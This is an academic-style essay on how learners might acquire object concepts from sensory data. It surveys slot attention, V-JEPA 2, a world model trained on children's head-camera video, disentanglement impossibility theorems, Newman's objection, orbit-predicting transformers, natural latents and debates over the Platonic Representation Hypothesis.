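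They also blame the division that produces the weights w_ij. Suppose a teapot moves in front of the cup and fills all four patches. The teapot's slot now has a share of 0.95 in each patch and the cup's slot has 0.05. Dividing each slot's shares by their total gives 0.25 per patch for both slots, so the cup's slot takes in as much of the teapot as the teapot's own slot does. By the time the cup reappears, its slot may have come to represent the teapot instead.

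Tran and colleagues therefore give each slot two vectors, one for appearance and one for identity, and shrink the updates of slots with small shares. On YouTube videos, their method had an adjusted Rand index of 55.0 over whole clips, compared with 46.0 for the best earlier method. This measure falls when slots swap. Their system kept the same slot on a bear that disappeared behind a waterfall and came out again. They still fix the number of slots in advance, and they list long occlusions as an open problem. Recognising the same cup the next morning would mean bridging a far longer gap than any in these tests.

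### Predicting what a mask hides

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, has no slots. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, cut each video clip into small blocks, two frames long and 16 pixels square, and hide some of them. An encoder E turns the visible part of the clip, x, into features. A second network P receives these features along with markers Δ for the positions of the hidden blocks. Its task is to predict the features that the encoder would produce for the hidden blocks if it had the complete clip y. Training minimises

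‖P(Δ, E(x)) − E̅(y)‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences over the hidden blocks. E̅ is a slowly changing average of the encoder's recent versions, and the training step does not adjust it directly. This precaution guards against the trivial solution of mapping every clip to the same features.

A network that predicts pixels has to predict details as small as individual blades of grass. Assran and colleagues train their network to predict features instead, so that it can ignore such details and keep what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object.

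Researchers test whether a network like this has learned anything about objects with a method from infant psychology called violation of expectation. Babies tend to look longer at impossible events, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen. Researchers show the network two videos, one possible and one impossible, and count the pair as correct if its prediction error is larger for the impossible one. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, was correct on 98 per cent of pairs in a test called IntPhys and 62 per cent in another called InfLevel. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A version trained on only one week of unique video still did significantly better than chance.

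The gap between 98 and 62 suggests that the ability depends a lot on the scenes. *IntPhys 2* (2025) calls the scenes in the original IntPhys very basic and introduces a harder test with photorealistic scenes, shadows and moving cameras. A high score also doesn't show what the network represents. If its error jumps when a ball fails to come out from behind a screen, it may represent that particular ball as still existing, or it may only have learned that ball-like features usually reappear on the far side. A better test of re-identification would have two different-looking balls swap places behind the screen and require the network to predict which comes out where.

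### A world model from a child's camera

In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) aimed to train a model on video similar in amount and kind to what a child sees. They used BabyView, which contains 868 hours of video from head cameras worn by 34 children aged about five months to five years. This amounts to roughly three months of waking life.

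One network is trained on pairs of video frames less than half a second apart. It receives all of the first frame but only a random tenth of the later one, about a hundred tiny patches, and predicts the rest of the later frame pixel by pixel. The patches are too few to show what things look like, so the network has to get that information from the first frame. The patches mostly add information about how the objects and the camera have moved. After training, a researcher can therefore prompt the network with a movement by altering a few patches.

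To find a cup in a picture, the researcher takes a patch from the cup, shifts it slightly, and presents it as part of an imaginary second frame. The network then predicts the rest of that frame. If it has learned that cups move in one piece, the whole cup shifts in the prediction and the table stays where it was. The researcher compares this with the prediction for an unshifted patch, works out how far each point has moved, and counts every pixel that moved more than a threshold as part of the object. Aw and colleagues write the general procedure as

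x_δ = perturb(x);  δΨ = compare(Ψ(x), Ψ(x_δ));  output = aggregate(δΨ),

where Ψ is the trained network and x its normal input. They read out the motion between two real frames in a similar way, by adding a small tracer and following it into the prediction. They obtain depth by treating the pictures from two side-by-side cameras as the two frames, since nearer things shift further between them. They call all this "zero-shot" because the network gets no examples of the tasks.

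This procedure comes closer than slot attention to the everyday idea of an object because it groups pixels by whether they would move together, so in principle it could separate a white cup from a white saucer.

The network trained on the children's recordings, without any labels, judged which of two points was further away with more than 90 per cent accuracy. It was competitive with systems trained on labelled examples at following points between frames of real videos. It rivalled several networks trained on COCO's human outlines at outlining objects, but did slightly worse than SAM2, SAM's successor. Results were similar on most tasks when Aw and colleagues used only 132 hours from one child, which is less than two weeks of waking time at ten hours a day. Showing the network this child's recordings only once, in order of the child's age, made little difference.

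Aw and colleagues also tested physical reasoning, using short clips of a hand moving one or two objects. In some clips the hand moved the top object and in others the one supporting it, which are the two cases that matter for the cup and saucer. The network scored nearly 100 per cent in most categories. V-JEPA 2 matched it after its usual training, but did worse when trained on the children's recordings. This is good evidence that the network can anticipate the effects of some interventions it never performs.

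But the test was fairly easy. The network received the hand's final position, and a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was, so a rough guess in the right direction could pass. The test also left out object permanence, because a network with only two frames has no memory of a cup that a teapot hid a minute earlier. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) raises the more general concern that better learning from video may not be enough.

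### Kant's rules as a program

The Apperception Engine, an older system, makes all its assumptions explicit. *Making Sense of Sensory Input* (2021), by Richard Evans and colleagues, describes how the engine takes a symbolic record of sensor readings and searches for a theory that explains it. The theory consists of objects, their starting states and a set of if-then laws, and it can include objects that no sensor detects. Evans and colleagues took the constraints on these theories from Immanuel Kant's account of how a mind unifies its experience. Relations must connect all the objects, each property must belong to a group of mutually exclusive alternatives, and every change must follow from a law. The engine looks for the shortest theory that meets these conditions.

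The engine solved small problems, including simple tunes, puzzles about continuing a sequence, and scenes in which one object hides another. A later version added a neural network so it could start from images of a simple grid game. The search requires much more computation as the problems grow, which is one reason most research on objects in photographs and video has used neural networks instead. But anyone can read the engine's assumptions directly. A preference for short theories would also give the learner who never sees a saucer without a cup a reason to choose between the two models, though it might well choose the one that treats cup and saucer as a single thing.

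### How raw are the data?

Neural networks have assumptions of this sort too, and Aw and colleagues measured how much their network's assumptions contributed. They trained a second network that received the same total amount of information but with both frames partly hidden. They then read objects and motion out of each network in two ways, using either their shifting procedure or a method that matched similar features. Of the four combinations, the original network with the shifting procedure did best on every task. With feature matching, the original network was only about as good as other networks that learn without labels. The objects therefore came partly from the readout, which people designed knowing that objects move as wholes, and not from the video alone.

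Aw and colleagues compare this to a form of nativism, the view that some knowledge or mental machinery is inborn. They suggest that evolution could have supplied the learning method and the readouts, while children learn the content from experience. That seems a fair reading, and their results are evidence against the claim that children need many inborn concepts to see objects. But a rule that whatever moves together is one object is close to a concept itself, so machinery and content are harder to separate than the comparison implies.

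V-JEPA 2's designers built in fewer assumptions about objects, but they made more choices about the training data. Assran and colleagues used over a million hours of internet video, including many tutorials, and set the proportions of the sources by hand. They searched the largest source for scenes resembling those in four smaller datasets, most of which show people performing everyday actions. This selection raised average accuracy on their recognition tasks by 1.4 points over the unfiltered source. Tutorials are already selective before any filtering, because the people filming them choose what to show and usually keep it in view. Locatello and colleagues made a similar choice on a smaller scale when they cropped images to centre the objects.

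Of these datasets, the 132 hours of video from a single child come closest to the experience of one subject, which is what the constructional account needs. Nobody curated the video for training a machine, but the child turned towards things, picked them up and saw what happened, and adults no doubt held things out for the child to look at. The network was trained only on recorded video, so its training was passive by Pezzulo and colleagues' definition, but the child and adults had shaped what the video showed. A useful comparison would be to train the network on the same amount of video from a camera that nobody aimed, in a room where nobody handled anything. If the results were much worse, the network's success would owe more to interaction than its training method suggests.

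For now, these systems cast doubt on the strong claim that nobody could acquire any object concept without a partner's corrections. No partner corrected the zero-shot world model during training, yet it can separate many objects from their surroundings and predict what some of them will do when a hand moves them. It has not been shown to re-identify a particular cup after a long gap, or to discover and fix its own mistakes. It also has no names for things, although other researchers have used similar recordings to link words to objects. Its success doesn't show that a system can learn object concepts from experience without built-in assumptions. Several mathematical theorems rule out learning hidden variables that way in general.

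## What sensory data leave undetermined

The learner that never sees a bare saucer lacks one piece of evidence that a single extra recording could supply. Other questions about hidden variables stay open no matter how many recordings a learner has. The simplest example involves only the size and brightness of a cup.

### Turning the axes by 45 degrees

Suppose every image shows one cup, and the images differ only in the cup's size and brightness. Let s be its size and b its brightness, each measured from the average and scaled to follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The two are independent, so knowing a cup's size doesn't help predict its brightness. A process g, however complicated, turns each pair into an image, g(s, b). The learner receives only the images.

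Now define two other variables by rotating the first two through 45 degrees:

u = (s − b)/√2,  v = (s + b)/√2

A cup with a high v is big and bright, and a cup with a high u is big and dim. Like s and b, u and v are independent standard normal variables, because the probability density of s and b is proportional to exp(−(s² + b²)/2). This density depends only on the distance from the centre, which rotation doesn't change.

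To get the same images from u and v, we need a second image-maker that undoes the rotation before it draws:

g′(u, v) = g((u + v)/√2, (v − u)/√2)

For example, a cup of average brightness and above-average size might have s = 1 and b = 0. Then u and v are both 0.71. g′ recovers s = 1 and b = 0 from these values and draws exactly the same picture. The two image-makers have the same probability of producing any given image, so even an infinite collection of images could not be evidence for one over the other.

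A learner that settles on u and v loses no information and makes no mistake about any image, but it fails the separation test. When someone switches on a lamp, the cup's brightness changes and its size does not, yet both u and v change. If the learner imagines a scene in which only u is higher, the cup is both bigger and dimmer.

### Stirring the square

Normal distributions are unusually symmetrical, and other distributions avoid this problem. If s and b are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, their possible values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, and u and v are no longer independent, because v must be 0 when u is at its maximum. A learner that looks for independent variables can therefore find the original axes. Linear independent component analysis uses this idea to separate signals that add together in unknown proportions, such as several voices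 reaching several microphones.

Images depend on their causes in far more complicated ways. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that once we allow curved transformations as well as rotations, the problem returns for evenly spread factors too. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) works through one of Hyvärinen and Pajunen's constructions. It takes a circle of radius c around the centre of the square, leaves every point outside the circle in place, and turns each point inside it by an angle a(r − c), where r is the point's distance from the centre. With a = 3.6 and c = 0.9, points on the circle stay in place and points near the centre turn through slightly more than half a circle.

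Each thin ring turns as a unit, so the points still fill the square evenly. The new variables are therefore independent and evenly spread, like the old ones, but inside the circle each of them mixes size with brightness. Ghosh and colleagues used this example against a theorem that Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan had posted in 2021, which was roughly that a learner can recover the factors if every combination of their values is possible. Every combination of the new variables' values is possible too, and Wang and Jordan have since added another assumption.

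### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general result of this kind. Suppose there are two or more independent factors z₁, …, z_d with density p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z;
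- every component of f(z) depends on every one of the original factors, or in symbols, ∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 almost everywhere for all i and j.

The 45-degree example suggests a way to build such a function, which is to stretch or squeeze each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate the results, and then reverse the first step. There are infinitely many rotations to choose from.

Suppose a method finds a representation that separates the factors z perfectly. If the true factors had instead been f(z), and the process that made the images had first undone f, the method would have received the same images and produced the same representation, but that representation would mix up all the true factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even unlimited data would not distinguish the two cases.

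The theorem covers methods that make no assumptions about how images arise. Real images may have structure that a learner can exploit, so Locatello and colleagues conclude that the task requires inductive biases, not that it is hopeless in practice. Inductive biases are assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some solutions to others, and they have to match the process that produces the data.

They also trained more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of images, using six methods designed to separate factors, and none did so reliably. According to the commentary, the choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in scores, and much of the rest came from settings and the random numbers that started each run. Reusing settings that had worked on another dataset beat a random choice only 59 per cent of the time. Some runs did separate the factors well, but the researchers could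 identify them only with labels giving the true factors, so a learner without labels would not know which of its attempts had succeeded.

### Newman's objection

Carnap wanted to describe the world entirely through patterns of relations, but a result in logic limits what such descriptions can convey. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that perception reveals only the structure of the external world. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that if we know only its structure, we know almost nothing about it.

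A theory might consist only of the claim that there are four things and a relation that links one of them to each of the other three. Any four things make this theory true, such as the Moon, a spoon, Paris and a sneeze. Logicians treat any list of pairs as a relation, so the pairs Moon–spoon, Moon–Paris and Moon–sneeze form a relation with the right structure. The same method works for any structure. As Kleiner explains in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, one can match the structure's members with those of any collection of the same size, then copy the links across. A purely structural description of the world therefore specifies only how many things there are. But physicists had to look for evidence that matter is made of atoms, and could not have settled the question by counting. Demopoulos and Friedman report in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* that Newman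 used this example himself.

Newman argued that even an arbitrary list of pairs can match a real relation. If we label the Moon with a Latin letter and the other three things with Greek letters, "has a label from a different alphabet" is a real relation that links exactly the right pairs. Russell cannot reply that the theory is about a more important relation, because on his view we know nothing about these relations except their pattern, and all the candidates have the same pattern.

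Carnap's restriction to "founded" relations, those a person can experience, would exclude the list about the Moon and the spoon. It would also exclude the shuffled list of similar experiences, since nobody experiences the shuffled pairs as alike. But Carnap proposed treating "founded" as a term of logic, which is hard to defend. Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, point out that logical notions apply in every situation, so they cannot rule out any particular one. They treat foundedness as an empirical matter and accept that this means giving up pure structuralism.

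The restriction also helps less with things outside experience. Carnap's subject can notice that two colours are alike, but Russell was concerned with relations among physical objects that nobody experiences directly. Bueno and Meier extend "experienceable" to relations that people can detect with instruments. Kleiner describes the philosopher Holger Lyre's proposal that the sense organs carry some spatial and temporal relations over into the brain. On either view, a causal connection between the learner and the world answers Newman's objection, and a solitary robot with a camera has such a connection. For the robot, the nearest thing to a founded relation might be a similarity measure that an engineer built into its network.

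### How the two results differ

Newman's objection applies to descriptions with no connection to observation, whereas the theorem about independent factors applies to a learner whose hidden variables are tied to images. The learner that uses u and v can describe any cup completely and work out how common such cups are, and anyone who knew the rotation could convert u and v back to size and brightness. The learner has only failed to find the variables that can change separately in the world.

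The two problems also need different remedies. Adding structural conditions to Newman's theory does not help, because any large enough collection can still satisfy the more complicated structure that results. For the cup, further assumptions about the pattern of the data can be enough, because the images already connect the variables to the world.

### Time, pairs and parts

One such assumption is that factors change independently over time. Suppose the learner watches a video in which the cup's size changes slowly as the camera drifts towards it, while its brightness flickers under passing clouds. Size has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next, and brightness has a correlation of 0.1. Within a single frame, u and v are still independent, but the covariance between u in one frame and v in the next is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4. If the learner assumes that no factor helps predict another,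 it can reject u and v, along with every other rotation except quarter turns, which only swap the variables or reverse their signs. This test fails if size and brightness change at the same rate, because the covariance is then zero.

Pairs of views can also help. Suppose the learner receives two pictures of the same cup, taken before and after someone switches on a lamp that raises b by 1. The pictures differ only in brightness if the learner describes them by size and brightness, but they differ in both variables if it uses u and v, since u falls by 0.71 and v rises by 0.71. A learner that expects paired pictures to share some of their factors should prefer size and brightness. The pairs could come from another person, but also from a cloud moving off the sun or from the learner's own two eyes. A learner that could work the lamp itself could produce pairs at will.

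Ghosh and colleagues list several results that use time, multiple views or other extra information to recover factors even when the process that generates images from them is complicated. Most of these results also assume that the factors are independent, at least once the extra information is taken into account. This assumption is a serious limitation when saucers nearly always appear with cups in the learner's data.

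A third kind of assumption concerns how objects combine in an image. Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, proved a theorem for scenes with several objects, each described by its own slot. The image-maker f turns all the slots into an image, and the theorem assumes that:

- f is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse, so different scenes never produce the same image;
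- f is *compositional*, meaning that a small change to the scene can alter any one pixel through at most one slot;
- f is *irreducible*, meaning roughly that the pixels of one object share information and do not split into two unrelated parts.

The learner's encoder turns images into slots without losing information, and its decoder is also compositional. The theorem then implies that each slot corresponds to exactly one true object. If the learner spread a cup over two slots, at least one pixel would depend on both slots, because the parts of the cup share information. This cannot happen with a compositional decoder.

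This can help the learner that never sees a bare saucer. If the cups and saucers in its recordings vary independently in colour, and the cups sit in slightly different places on the saucers, the conditions can in principle pick out two objects. The theorem does not require the two objects to be statistically independent, but it also does not guarantee that the learner would recognise a bare saucer. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) treats handling new combinations as a separate problem.

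Real scenes often break these assumptions. If a cup casts a shadow on its saucer, the brightness of the shaded pixels depends on both objects. A cup whose handle varied independently of its bowl might count as two objects. The theorem also separates only objects, not the properties of a single object, so a slot for the cup could still contain u and v instead of size and brightness. Brady and colleagues also note that none of the object-learning methods they knew of explicitly trained for compositionality. Those methods may have come close to it by accident, for example because their slots had limited capacity.

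### Orbits without gravity

A large network trained on enough data might find the right variables anyway, if they are the best way to predict. Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the geometry of ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², which also applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that learns to predict orbits also acquires Newton's mechanics.

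Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. The network received the planets' positions at regular intervals and predicted their next positions. Its predictions were extremely accurate for solar systems it had not seen, with an average squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than that from guessing that the planet would not move.

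Next, they gave the network new tasks that depend on a solar system's Newtonian state, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) on 100 small datasets. In each dataset, the answer was a simple function of this state. A network that used the state should treat similar states alike, but this network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

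Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to predict the force of gravity, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. For comparison, they gave a much simpler method the true state of each system and had it copy answers from the most similar known cases. The same search then recovered Newton's law for all five samples, so the fine-tuning data contained enough information to recover the law.

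One possible objection is that a network could not have learned the planets' masses from the original orbits, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path around a much heavier sun. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the paths, and it still did poorly after they gave it a few correct answers for each system it was tested on.

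Experiments by Vafa and colleagues with the board game Othello suggest that networks learn enough about the board to tell which moves are legal, but not the full position. After training on the moves of many games, the networks nearly always predicted a legal next move. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, they often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. Predicting a legal move requires a network to distinguish boards that allow different moves, but not boards that allow the same ones.

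Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure with orbits partly to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting vector, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

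With 100 past positions, the network's internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less accurately. With only two, it was the other way round. Two positions suffice in their simulations because, over a short time step Δt, Newton's mechanics gives

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The network with the longer history predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So the more accurate network used Kepler's variables, and Newton's appeared only when the researchers imposed a restriction they chose because they already knew Newton's mechanics.

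Liu and colleagues' success is also narrower than it may look. They gave every sun the same mass, so the acceleration depends only on the planet's position. If suns differed in mass, as in the main experiments by Vafa and colleagues, two positions would not be enough to predict the third. Liu and colleagues also measured whether the force could be read from the network's activity, which is an easier test than whether the network uses the force on new tasks.

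### What this means for the constructional account

These results refute the idea that a learner can construct the right concepts from sensory data without assumptions, however much data it has and however well it predicts. They are compatible with a constructional account that allows assumptions. Carnap relied on some, such as the rule that colours should change as slowly as possible. This rule resembles the assumptions about time that help with size and brightness.

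The results also don't show that a learner needs other people. A partner who said which cups were big and which were bright would solve the rotation problem, but so would the flickering clouds. A partner who had learned from the same images without labels might also have settled on u and v. The two could then agree about every cup without either having separated size from brightness. It is harder to see how a solitary learner could find out that its assumptions don't fit the world, especially when its predictions are already good.

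## Whether separate learners reach the same concepts

If the world favours certain concepts, learners that never interact should arrive at the same ones. Other people would then matter less to grounding than they do in the social account. Some researchers study the mathematical conditions under which two learners' hidden variables must match. Others measure how similar separately trained networks are.

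### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain their observations with different hidden variables. The paper asks when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out hers. The guarantee has to hold for any variable Bob might use that explains everything the observations have in common.

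Suppose a cup is equally likely to be white or blue, and X₁ and X₂ are close-up photographs of two parts of it. Each photograph also contains random specks that have nothing to do with the other photograph. Alice's hidden variable Λ is the cup's colour, which meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, or in symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Someone who already knows the colour learns nothing about one photograph from the other.
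- *Redundancy*: either photograph alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and that both of their variables satisfy mediation. Alice's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

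Bob might use a clumsier variable that combines the colour with the pattern of specks in the first photograph. This also satisfies mediation, and it determines Alice's variable, although hers does not determine his. Any other variable Bob could use would also determine Alice's, because it must capture everything the two photographs have in common, including the colour.

The "only if" part holds because Bob could use the photograph X₁ itself as his hidden variable, since it trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable would then have to be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ alone as well, which is the redundancy condition. If both learners use natural latents, each variable determines the other, and they differ only in their labels.

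The theorem tolerates small errors. Suppose each photograph shows the wrong colour one time in a hundred. Someone who sees one photograph then has about 0.08 bits of uncertainty left about the colour, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. If Bob's variable satisfies mediation, someone who knows its value has at most about 0.16 bits of uncertainty left about Alice's variable, which is the sum for the two photographs.

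Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether most came up heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation. The majority result is nearly redundant, because on average the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, which make up roughly 6 per cent of the possibilities. The theorem implies that the bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

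### Hot gas, cups and ownership

"Mostly heads" is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation. Even if Carol knows that most flips in both batches came up heads, learning that the first batch had 950 heads still makes about 950 in the second much more likely. Many everyday words, such as "hot" and "tall", also split a finer-grained quantity at some threshold.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is close to being a natural latent. It can be determined from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once it is known, distant portions provide almost no further information about each other. If Alice has a concept of gas above 30 degrees, and Bob can explain what these portions have in common, then Bob can work out whether her concept applies. But the theorem doesn't imply that Bob will have a concept of his own with a boundary at 30 degrees rather than 25.

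The concept of a cup might fail both conditions. A handle seen in close-up could belong to a jug, so one part does not always reveal the kind of object. Knowing that the object is a cup also does not make its parts independent, since a cup with a white handle is likely to have a white bowl. Ownership fails more obviously, because photographs of a cup do not normally show whose it is. Ownership might still be a natural latent over other observations, such as what two housemates each say about the cup. A learner would have to observe people to acquire that concept, but perhaps would not need to join the conversation.

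Which latents are natural depends on the choice of X₁ and X₂, which the theorem takes as given. For two photographs of the same cup under the same lamp, size and brightness together can form a natural latent. So can the rotated variables u and v, and the two pairs are equivalent under the theorem because each determines the other. A photograph of the cup and one of a spoon under the same lamp might have only the lighting in common, which would single out brightness. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the learners can agree on how to divide up their observations. People can do this by talking, but the theorem does not cover how learners that never meet would do it.

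### Comparing nearest neighbours

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes were converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Images and texts are the shadows, and the networks supposedly recover the reality that casts them. They expected larger networks to converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and because networks tend to find simple solutions.

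Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument relies on how often things occur together. Suppose cups appear in 10 per cent of scenes, saucers in 5 per cent, and both in 4 per cent. If cups and saucers were independent, both would appear in only 0.5 per cent. The two therefore occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, and the logarithm of this ratio (log₂ 8 = 3) is their *pointwise mutual information*. Huh and colleagues showed that some networks, trained to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs, learn vectors whose similarities equal the pointwise mutual information up to a constant. If every event had exactly one image and one caption, the pointwise mutual information would be the same for images and text, and so would the similarities.

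This one-to-one assumption does not hold for real data. Huh and colleagues themselves point out that an image can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that language may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse.

To test the hypothesis, they used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision network represented most similarly. They then found the ten other captions that a language model represented as most similar to the image's own caption. The score for item i is

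s_i = |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k,

where the two sets contain the item's nearest neighbours and k is 10. For example, if a photograph of a cup and its caption have two neighbours in common, the score is 0.2. The final score is the average over all the items. This method never compares an image vector directly with a text vector, so it does not matter that the two networks use different coordinates.

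Better language models tended to score higher, but the best score was only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that an image and its caption shared, on average, 1.6 of their ten neighbours. Random neighbours would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement or a sign of major differences.

### Shuffled captions

Larger networks can look more alike merely because they are larger. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two reasons. The first is width, the number of values in each vector. When vectors are long compared with the number of test items, some measures show similarity even between random vectors. The second is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 40-layer networks allow 1,600 comparisons, while two ten-layer networks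 allow 100, so the best score for the deeper pair is likely to be higher by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the items so that captions no longer belong to their images. They then repeat the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the corrected score is

max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

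For example, if the original score is 0.40 and τ is 0.30, the corrected score is 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, again using 1,024 Wikipedia items. One of their measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities among all the items. The correction lowered its correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that better networks are more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between items. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

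### Fifteen million images

The ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 items may not be very near. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car might be any other car, because nothing is closer. In a larger one, a vision network might pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same model of car, so their choices no longer match, even though both are reasonable.

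Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (*Back into Plato's Cave*, 2026) therefore kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million items, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the score for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The ten-neighbour score is still hundreds of times higher than chance, but in the examples they show, most of the remaining matches are near-duplicates. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so a larger collection does not by itself eliminate agreement.

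The score for images and text stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours to 1 per cent of each collection. Ten neighbours in a collection of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent. The agreement that survived the correction by Gröger and colleagues was therefore mostly about broad categories, although they described it as local.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, to see whether agreement with vision models still rose with ability. It partly did when they measured ability by text prediction or common-sense questions, but not when they used tests of reasoning and knowledge.

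Short captions might explain the lack of detailed agreement, since they leave out much of the image. Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words, which Google's Gemini wrote for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into labelled classes. Longer captions increased agreement, but the improvement levelled off between 100 and 250 words. On CKA, a measure that mostly reflects a few broad differences between images, the agreement between vision and language reached 83 to 92 per cent of that between two vision networks. On a measure that compares the full ranking of distances, it reached only 51 to 58 per cent.

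This is a serious problem for the Platonic hypothesis, but less so for the idea that separate learners can reach the same concepts. Two people can share the concept of a cup but have different conceptions of it, as when one judges similarity between cups by shape and the other by maker. Agreement on broad categories may therefore be enough for learners to share a concept.

Alignment also varies widely between images, which an average score hides. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, rotated the vectors of four vision networks into a common space and ranked the 1,024 images by how much their vectors differed across the networks. For the images whose vectors differed least, alignment between vision and language networks was up to twice as high as for random images. Hosseini and colleagues have not yet identified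 what these images have in common. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the related point that models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment fully, because it also depends on the test data.

### Two views of one scene

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) gives conditions under which separate networks provably learn matching representations. The networks learn from positive pairs, which are inputs that the training treats as views of the same thing. Suppose an image network and a text network receive pairs that relate the same states of the world, and the best solution is unique up to a rotation. The two networks then learn the same vectors up to a rotation, because they are solving the same mathematical problem in different coordinates.

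The choice of training pairs strongly affects what a network represents. Two crops of one photograph share lighting and viewpoint, so a network trained on them may use part of its vector to represent these features, which have no counterpart in a text network. Two separate descriptions of a scene may share only the scene. Balestriero and LeCun also treat ordinary language-model training as a poor choice of pairs, because the beginning and continuation of a document share its style and wording.

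They trained a text network with 109 million parameters on descriptions from 940 million web images. It scored 0.184 on the nearest-neighbour test, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the choice of pairs can matter more than the size of the network. But the score comes from the usual 1,024 Wikipedia items, so it provides little evidence about detailed agreement. The theorem guarantees agreement only up to a rotation, so it does not determine whether learners use size and brightness or the rotated variables u and v.

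When the pairs are captions, people have already decided which descriptions belong to the same scene. Video frames could provide pairs with less human help, and so could a robot that looks at the same table twice. Balestriero and LeCun tried video on a small scale but left the large-scale version for images to future work.

### What the shared patterns stand for

*The Concept of Representation in ML*, published in July 2026, objects that even perfect alignment between two networks would not settle what they represent. The similarities among their states would match whether the shared states stood for cups or for images of cups, so the disjunction problem applies to the pair just as it does to a single network.

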